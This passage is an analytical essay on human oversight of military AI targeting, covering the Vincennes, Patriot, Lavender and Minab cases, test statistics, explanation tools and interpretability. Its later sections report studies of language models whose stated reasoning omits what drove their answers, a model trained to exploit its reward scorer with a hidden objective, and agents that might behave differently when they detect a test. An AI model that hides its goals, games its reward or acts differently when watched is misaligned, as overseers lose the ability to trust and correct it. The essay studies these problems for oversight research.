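In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a more realistic task. They built a close copy of an AI decision-support system that recommends targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, not automation bias, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

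In Shereshevsky's (2026) study, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky points out that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, but warns that his is a single study with clear limitations.

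The result is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to software, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. A person who approves fewer strikes of every kind will stop more wrongful attacks but also more legitimate ones, which raises both *c* and *r*. More detailed information that makes people more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if those strikes are sound.

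These experiments also provide little evidence about declines in vigilance or skill, which develop over hours or years. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Mackworth's volunteers were still performing well 12 minutes into their task.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its crew made the decision to fire. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter about to attack them.

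A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had worked properly. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one of them had linked it with a military code that probably came from another aircraft. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

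Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They say Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. This goes further than the inquiry's findings. Aegis recorded data from which a careful person could have worked out that the aircraft was probably an airliner, but it did not present that conclusion to the crew. The crew seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted the system. The displays made the data harder to interpret. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

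The case therefore mainly suggests that people under pressure can introduce an error that was not in the machine's data, and it is only weak evidence about trust in machines.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March it destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April it destroyed a Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn blame a combination of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units relied on automated settings by default.

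Patriot had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. A British board of inquiry found that its criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery was also cut off from the wider communications network, so the crew could not check what their system showed against another source.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

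The Hornet case involved confusion about the system's mode. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a Patriot battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without further orders once the launchers were ready. The missile track was false, and the Hornet was flying nearby.

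In both cases, the crews had good reason to suspect a false alarm. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew trained to expect many missiles and few friendly aircraft would not think of the odds this way.

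John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the shootdowns, a senior Army officer asked him to explain the crews' apparent lack of vigilance and their "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley traced both to decisions the Army had made long before the war. It had automated most of the engagement and left crews to monitor the system, a task people do badly, and it had trained them largely through routine drills. Testing had already revealed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not respond adequately. Hawley concluded that crews need much deeper training to supervise an automated system than to operate a manual one, although armed forces often expect automation to reduce the need for training.

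The Vincennes crew shot down an airliner after misreading accurate data. An order to trust their system more might have prevented this, but the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado already trusted their system too much and accepted its wrong classification of the aircraft. Both crews would have done better with more time and a separate source of information.

### Lavender

Lavender and the targeting software behind the Minab strike were decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, so people ordered the attacks. These systems are relevant because an operator who approves a target chosen by an autonomous weapon does much the same job as an officer who approves a name or a building on a list.

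In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. One officer claimed to have spent "20 seconds for each target" and to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (quoted in Hill and Gerras's 2026 essay for the US Army War College). According to *+972*, the officers mainly used this time to check that the target was a man, even though the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

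If that is accurate, the review had almost no chance of catching the most important errors (*c* would be close to zero), however carefully the officer checked. Checking that a target is male can reveal that the software has wrongly selected a woman, but not that it has selected the wrong man or classified a police officer as a fighter.

The army denied the central claims. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, states the Israeli position that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. This position is consistent with the officers' account, since a commander can make a final decision in 20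 seconds.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting in the *Washington Post* and attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each target. Commanders are responsible for the policy whether they allowed hurried reviews or accepted a high rate of error.

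The officers' testimony also seems to conflict with Shereshevsky's finding that Israeli personnel were wary of software. But participants in an experiment consider a few cases and know that researchers are studying their decisions. An officer with a long list of targets may behave differently, especially if superiors have approved the software and expect quick results.

### Time pressure on reviewers

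Hill and Gerras argue that fast targeting software will overwhelm the people who are supposed to control it. Sensors and software call for decisions faster than people can make them, so a queue forms. Another officer quoted in the Lavender reports said of the queue, "You have another 36,000 waiting."

Hill and Gerras expect officers to clear the backlog of recommendations in ways that make their work manageable but their review less useful. Officers may approve recommendations in bundles, which leaves them "in the loop" for the bundle but not for each target in it. They may accept recommendations without proper checks. They may also change the software's settings without permission, for example to let it make more decisions itself or show less information about each one.

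AI systems can easily generate more targets than people have time to review properly. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. If a proper review took two hours, 50 targets would require 100 hours of work every day, or at least a dozen reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A single reviewer would have less than ten minutes per target in an eight-hour shift.

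Armed forces often advertise that software lets them do the same work with fewer people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who promised in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions but said that AI could turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". Some of those hours were probably wasted on copying data between systems. But people who handle a target at several stages have several chances to notice that something is wrong with it.

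Shereshevsky raises a separate concern, theoretical rather than experimental, about the number of attacks. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Software removes that limit. Even a reviewer who approved only lawful strikes could then preside over far more destruction than before.

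Hill and Gerras conclude that human control of every important decision will not work in high-intensity war, and that AI systems that decide by themselves are probably inevitable. They support this with psychology and examples, but they don't measure how reviewers perform in such a war. Their argument fits missile defence better than attacks on buildings, because a crew has only seconds to respond to a missile, while a building will usually still be there tomorrow. When a reviewer gets only a few minutes to check a building, the commander has often chosen that limit.

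### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

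The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, reported that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, but American targeting data still listed the site as military.

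The Pentagon had not published its investigation by early December, so everything known about the findings comes from leaks. Lawmakers said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since, according to Egypt Independent (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay secret until after the November elections.

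According to all the leaks, the intelligence was old. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials blamed the mistake on human error of a kind common in war and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained how reviewers could have missed the mistake. Newer satellite pictures showed the added walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who didn't compare them with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

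In July, CNN's sources added that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts for staff to verify old intelligence again, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the officials skipped the check because they ignored the software's correct warnings, not because they deferred to it.

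Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in the review, that investigators had found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, though its headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes noted that the unpublished inquiry left AI's role unresolved.

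American forces used AI-enabled software in the campaign. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers, although the *New York Times* reported that it did not directly create targets.

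The best-supported explanation is that people failed to update old intelligence and then approved a strike without verifying it. The evidence does not show that a model misidentified a school as a base in imagery. Maven could have recommended the site because a database still listed it as military, and conventional software would have done the same with that entry. Reliance on AI could still have contributed if staff treated a recommendation as proof that somebody had checked the data. Bloomberg's report makes it plausible that AI made this failure more likely, but that is not yet established.

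A recent photograph showing a playground would have raised the Minab reviewers' chance of catching the error without making them any more likely to reject genuine bases. More time would have helped only if they had used it to get a new photograph, and they apparently didn't need to understand the software better.

### What people add

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues for keeping people in control because of a mistake he made. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes what happened in August 2009, when his platoon was twenty hours into a battle in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

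Ramos still thinks it would be a mistake to hand such decisions to a machine. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air, where there are few objects they could misidentify. On a street in a ruined city, however, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge which from behaviour, context and what people usually do, whereas software compares the picture with patterns it has learned.

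Ramos's argument about streets is reasonable, but his own story doesn't support it well. He had experienced soldiers, several sources of information and a strong motive not to hit his own side, and he still got it wrong. He concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. A machine would then be checking a person's decision, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

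Unaided people make many such mistakes. The American aircrew who attacked the Kunduz hospital, for example, were not using an autonomous weapon. For some tasks, people do better by not intervening. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots remain responsible and watch closely, but they are supposed to stay "out of the loop". Kahn thinks merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

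A launch from a carrier is nearly the same every time, though, and engineers can test it thousands of times. A person is more useful where something may happen that the designers did not anticipate. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet missile alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would have been larger, which drew on knowledge of war rather than of his computer. A soldier can likewise recognise a wedding or a surrender even in a form they have never seen.

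People and machines can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose a machine wrongly recommends attacking 10% of civilian vehicles, and a person looking at separate evidence would wrongly attack 15%. If the weapon fires only when both agree, and their errors are independent, it attacks only 1.5% of civilian vehicles. But the weapon also misses more targets. If the machine recognises 90% of genuine targets and the person 85%, the weapon fires at only 76.5%. If the person relies on the same outdated map as the machine, their errors are not independent, and the weapon could still attack close to 10% of civilian vehicles.

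## What testing, explanations and interpretability can tell an operator

A person who checks a machine's answers needs some way to tell which are right. Engineers and researchers have proposed several aids, each of which could help an operator learn something different about a weapon: how it works, how it is likely to behave, under what conditions it fails, or why it made a particular choice. Testing mostly shows how the weapon behaves and, if testers vary the conditions enough, where it fails.

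### The tests that Directive 3000.09 requires

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the Department of Defense buys must go through realistic tests, regardless of how the Department buys it or whether the Pentagon's independent test office oversees it. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things nobody designed the weapon to do.

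Testing continues after the first operational trials. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using simulations and other automated tools where feasible. They must also look for new "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking. If an update lets a drone go straight from searching to attacking, the test office can order new trials of the whole system. Retraining a classifier is harder to handle this way, because the drone may keep the same states but attack different vehicles.

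The directive asks only for "sufficient confidence" in the weapon and doesn't specify how many trials are enough.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone completes *n* trials without attacking anything it shouldn't. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

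(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise that upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

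Few armed forces could afford to use up 30,000 loitering munitions in tests. Testers can fly drones without warheads or run simulations, but a simulation's results also depend on how accurately the programmers drew the trees and shadows. Taking 300 pictures of one truck on one flight doesn't provide 300 independent trials, because a classifier that gets the first picture right will probably get the next one right too.

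The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the tests. If 270 of the 300 clean trials took place over desert and 30 over farmland, the upper limit for farmland alone is about 10%. A crew that sees only "300 trials, no failures" cannot know this.

Even many varied trials can be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform somewhere new. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. The group warns that such a model can produce confident outputs even when it is wrong, so its operator may get no sign that the test results no longer apply.

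An enemy can make matters worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose a classifier misses one tank in a thousand, and only when the tank is under a striped tarpaulin. If an enemy discovers this and covers all its tanks with striped tarpaulins, the weapon will miss every one. The trial results no longer predict how the weapon will perform, because the conditions have changed even though the weapon hasn't. Retraining also makes old trial results less reliable, because they came from a different set of weights. Testers can rerun the new version on stored pictures quickly and cheaply, but those pictures also came from the old conditions.

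Test results are most useful to an operator when they are broken down by place, season, target type and software version, with the number of trials in each. A crew would learn more from an entry reading "snow: not tested" than from an average. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes something similar for procurement. Before the Department awards a contract, a standard "model card" would list the system's tests, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses.

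### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts

Someone also has to check that the trials were realistic and that the developers reported the failures. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to do this independently of the armed services. Under the directive, DOT&E oversees testing standards for autonomous weapons, and it approves the test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list.

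On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian posts to 30. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

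*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the effects. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or a merger with another programme. A breakdown of the posts by area totals only 89 before the cut, not 126, but it matches the figure of 30 afterwards and shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026.

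The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that the risk of forces receiving weapons with undocumented faults had increased. Breaking Defense reported that one of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare. That expertise matters to an office that oversees drone tests, because jamming is a common reason for making drones autonomous. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

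Another reason the office may overlook autonomous drones is that the Department buys many new weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's list, according to a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren (2026). The directive still requires the services to test weapons that aren't on the list, but they would largely be checking their own work.

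Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the office had also pulled its public reports from its website. These annual reports were one of the few ways outsiders could learn that a weapon had done badly in tests, although crews don't consult them before a launch.

DOT&E wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued its mission to ensure adequate testing, and GAO accepted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Nobody has shown that a faulty autonomous weapon reached troops because of the cuts, but fewer independent people now check the evidence that operators rely on. Liang reported that the Pentagon has also asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

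### Reported confidence and false alarms

An operator who knows a weapon's test results can still misread a single alert. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 95% of the targets and mistakenly flags 1% of the other objects. That gives 95 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so any single alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose a system scans 10,000 objects, 100 of which are targets. It flags 95 of the targets and 1% of the other 9,900 objects, which is 99. Only 95 of the 194 flagged objects, or 49%, are targets. An operator who approved every alert would attack more non-targets than targets.

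The result depends heavily on how common targets are, which has nothing to do with the quality of the classifier:

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alerts that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |

A crew could learn to trust a drone's alerts on a front line full of enemy vehicles, where nine alerts in ten are right, and then use it in a town where nine in ten are wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem with friendly aircraft.

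A display that reads "tank, 95%" may show the classifier's score, not the probability that the object is a tank. Engineers can calibrate the scores so that, in tests, 95% of the objects that score 0.95 are tanks. This calibration fails when the mixture of objects changes, for the same reason as in the table.

A better display would show what fraction of alerts were real targets in tests that resembled the present mission, and how many alerts those tests produced. "In similar areas, 49 of 100 alerts were real targets" is easy to understand and gives the operator a reason to check. If nobody knows how common targets are in the area, the display should show a range or a notice that there is no reliable estimate. It should also show the image, the next most likely label and the age of any stored intelligence about the site.

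The operator could then look for separate evidence. If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 real targets but only about one of the 99 false ones. About 99% of the objects that both sensors flagged would be real targets. Two cameras on the same drone would help much less, because the same shadow could cause the same error in both.

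### What explanation tools produce

An explanation tool tries to give the reason for a single alert, whereas statistics describe many at once. The most common kind for pictures is a heat map, which colours the parts that most affected the score. In one method, a program covers a small patch of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how far the score for "truck" falls. It repeats this over the whole picture and colours the patches that lowered the score most when covered. Other tools find the training pictures that most resemble the new one, or work out the smallest change to the picture that would have changed its label.

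A heat map can reveal an obvious fault. If the brightest patch is the snow beside a vehicle, the operator has good reason to doubt the label. But the map only shows which parts of the image influenced the label, not how the classifier used them. A classifier that correctly labels a truck and one that mistakes a tractor for a truck may both respond to the wheels.

Saliency maps may also be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same heat maps. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture and showed little of what the network had learned.

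### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. They also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.

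Other experiments from the same period were less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and machine. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted the participants. This matters for weapons because policies tend to treat transparency and good supervision as nearly the same thing.

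Doctors, who are used to interpreting images under pressure, did little better. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays, sometimes with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. Some of the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the illness, but this didn't reliably alert the clinicians to the bias.

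More recent trials have tested explanations in words, which is what an operator would get from an agent built on a language model. Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. He and colleagues (2025) let people question an AI system about its advice in conversation. This improved their understanding of the system and increased their trust in it, but they still relied on it too much, and more fluent conversation increased that over-reliance.

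The closest military evidence fits this pattern. In the 2026 experiment with Israeli personnel, giving participants more detail made them more willing to approve strikes recommended by software. No public trial appears to have tested whether explanations help weapon operators reject wrong targets.

Explanations seem to work best when they make an answer easy to check. In a maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people accepted fewer wrong routes when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the proposed route easy to verify. A weapon's display could do this by attaching the evidence for each claim. A coloured patch on a roof gives a reviewer nothing to investigate, but a label such as "Military site, according to an entry last verified in 2013" points to a record they can check.

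The time available for a decision limits how much these methods can help an operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. Five seconds may be long enough to notice that a supposed truck in the video is a bus, but too short to study a heat map or read a page of reasons.

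### Reading a network's internal workings

Interpretability researchers hope to explain the mechanism inside a neural network. The network computes with many small units called neurons, and each neuron's output is called its activation. Researchers try to find out what each neuron responds to and how neurons combine into circuits that produce an answer. They can test a proposed circuit by switching off or amplifying some of its parts and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

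For years, the main obstacle to interpreting neural networks was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a neuron in a drone's classifier also responded to two unrelated things, an engineer who saw it activate could not tell which one it had detected.

Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas. But the second network makes errors, and it can score well on common measures of success even when the original network has random weights and has learned nothing.

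In 2026 several researchers argued that a network's neurons were easier to understand than most people had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of an autoencoder's features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

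If these results hold for other networks, engineers may be able to inspect a model's mechanisms directly and avoid the errors that a second network adds. An auditor might discover, for example, that a neuron that responds to snow raises the score for "tank".

These findings are still far from giving an operator a tool to use in combat. The three results concern language models, and a drone's image classifier may be organised differently. Knowing each neuron's job is also not enough to explain an answer, because an answer depends on how thousands of neurons work together. In a model with a million neurons, the 10% without one main job would still number 100,000.

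Interpretability work has also been slow. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 summary of its research, reports that understanding the circuits Anthropic found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. AI systems now do much of the research in leading laboratories and may greatly reduce that time. Someone would still have to show that the resulting explanation of a decision was correct and that it helped a hurried operator make better choices. The trials of simpler explanations give little reason to assume that it would help.

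Interpretability work done on the ground could help crews sooner. An engineer who found the link between snow and tanks could order tests of empty snowfields, retrain the classifier and warn crews about any remaining fault, and the crews would need only that warning. Engineers could also program a drone to hold fire when particular neurons became active, since reading a few activations takes almost no time. They would have to measure how often this safeguard failed, as with any other alarm.

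### Whether a model's stated reasons are reliable

Asking a language model to explain its reasoning is much easier than tracing its circuits, but the explanation may not match what the model did. In its March 2025 research, Anthropic found that Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

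A second experiment tested whether models report what influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into questions and looked at the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

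Models have some access to their own workings. An October 2025 paper listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence of introspection. The researchers inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, the most capable model tested identified the concept about 20% of the time. A July 2026 Anthropic paper, summarised by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reported that Claude can describe and control a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic.

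A model's stated reason may be sincere, in that it reflects what the model can report, and still leave out what determined its decision. Anthropic encountered this problem when it investigated its models' attacks on real computer systems.

Operators should treat an agent's stated reason as a list of claims to check. If an agent recommends a warehouse because trucks arrived there at night, an analyst can look for the trucks. Finding them would not show whether they led the agent to choose the warehouse, or whether it had also counted on damage to a hospital.

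### Measuring intentions and using auditor AIs

Maoz fears that operators will misjudge what an AI system is pursuing. He proposes research that combines interpretability with methods for studying human intentions, and suggests building "auditor" AIs to monitor more capable systems.

Part of the first proposal can work without any theory of machine minds. In his example of the munitions store, staff could move the children's hospital twenty kilometres away on the planner's map and run the planner again. If the reported chance of success fell sharply, they would know that the plan depended on the hospital. Such tests reveal the reason for a choice even if nobody can read the network, and staff could run thousands of them before a war.

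This test has two weaknesses. Staff have to think of the hospital before they can move it on the map, although a program could try removing each protected site in turn. A capable agent might also recognise that the map is artificial and behave differently in real operations.

There is also evidence that investigators can sometimes find a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it questions. An operator in the field has the same limited access as the team that failed, so this work belongs with developers and government auditors.

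Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another system combined the results of many attempts. Those figures date from mid-2025, and current models would probably do better. However, the researchers in this test knew there was a hidden objective to find.

An auditor that watches real operations can raise far more false alarms than correct warnings when faults are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden fault like the hospital, and the auditor catches 90% of faulty plans but also objects to 2% of sound ones. In 10,000 plans, it would catch nine of the ten faulty ones and raise about 200 false alarms. Only about 4% of its warnings would be correct, and busy staff would soon learn to dismiss them, much as officials reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

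Auditors may also have the same faults as the systems they monitor, especially if developers train both on similar data. A model's written reasoning can mislead an auditor that relies on it, as it would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A military auditor should therefore check proposed actions against independent maps, no-strike lists and recent pictures, and give little weight to the planner's explanation.

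Maoz wants auditors to be transparent, which makes sense for narrow checks. For example, a short program that anyone can read can flag any target whose data is more than a year old. But a system that judges whether a complicated plan is what the commander meant would probably need a large model of its own. Its developers would have to earn trust in it by planting known faults in plans and publishing how many it caught and how many false alarms it raised.

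### Training operators

Test results help only if they reach the people who launch the weapon. The directive requires training in a weapon's capabilities and limits, but doesn't require anyone to measure whether operators understand them. A trainer could easily do this by showing a crew 100 recorded scenes and asking what the drone would do in each. If it attacked in 40 of them and the crew expected this in only 25, they would learn that the drone attacks more often than they had thought. The scenes would have to include rare and awkward cases, since a crew could score well on easy ones by assuming that the drone is always right.

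Predicting what a machine will do and catching its mistakes are different skills, as the apartment-price experiment showed, so crews need practice at both. After each software update, they also need a short new exercise using scenes in which the old and new versions behave differently. This would be quick to prepare because a computer can run both versions on the same recordings and find these scenes.

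Training operators cannot make up for missing tests. If no one has flown a drone over snow, the trainer doesn't know how it behaves there either.

### Limits on use

Commanders can also reduce how much anyone needs to know by limiting the area a weapon searches. Suppose a drone mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military trucks. If it searches a district with 100 civilian vehicles, it has a 63% chance of misidentifying at least one. If it searches a short stretch of road with two, the chance is about 2%.

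If the tests were misleading and the true error rate is 5%, a mistake becomes almost certain in the district, while on the road the chance rises to about 10%. Even a drone that attacked everything on the road could hit at most two civilian vehicles, and if there are no civilians there, the error rate hardly matters. A tight limit on area thus protects people from flaws the testers missed, which no explanation tool can do.

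Limits on duration work in a similar way, because a commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date. If three civilian vehicles an hour turn onto the road, a munition that searches for ten minutes will encounter an average of 0.5 vehicles, while one that circles for nine hours, as a Harpy can, will encounter an average of 27.

Limiting a weapon to certain types of target reduces the number of objects it could confuse with its target and the amount of context it needs. Civilians own trucks, but not tanks or air defence radars. People are the hardest case because, as Ramos points out, a figure in an upstairs window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. A commander who restricts a weapon to tanks doesn't have to know how well it can distinguish between the two, as long as it reliably ignores people.

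The Red Cross's proposed limits on target type, area and duration follow this logic. The directive's rule on time and area sets no maximum for either. A commander with little test data could start with a smaller area and a shorter search, and extend both as evidence accumulates.

Such limits make the weapon less useful militarily, since a drone confined to the short road will miss the tank in the next village. They also rely on equipment that can fail. A clock is dependable, but a drone that has lost satellite navigation may leave its area without detecting that it has done so. Above all, narrow limits make the operator rely on knowledge of the place instead of knowledge of the weapon, and knowledge of the place can also be wrong, as it was in Minab.
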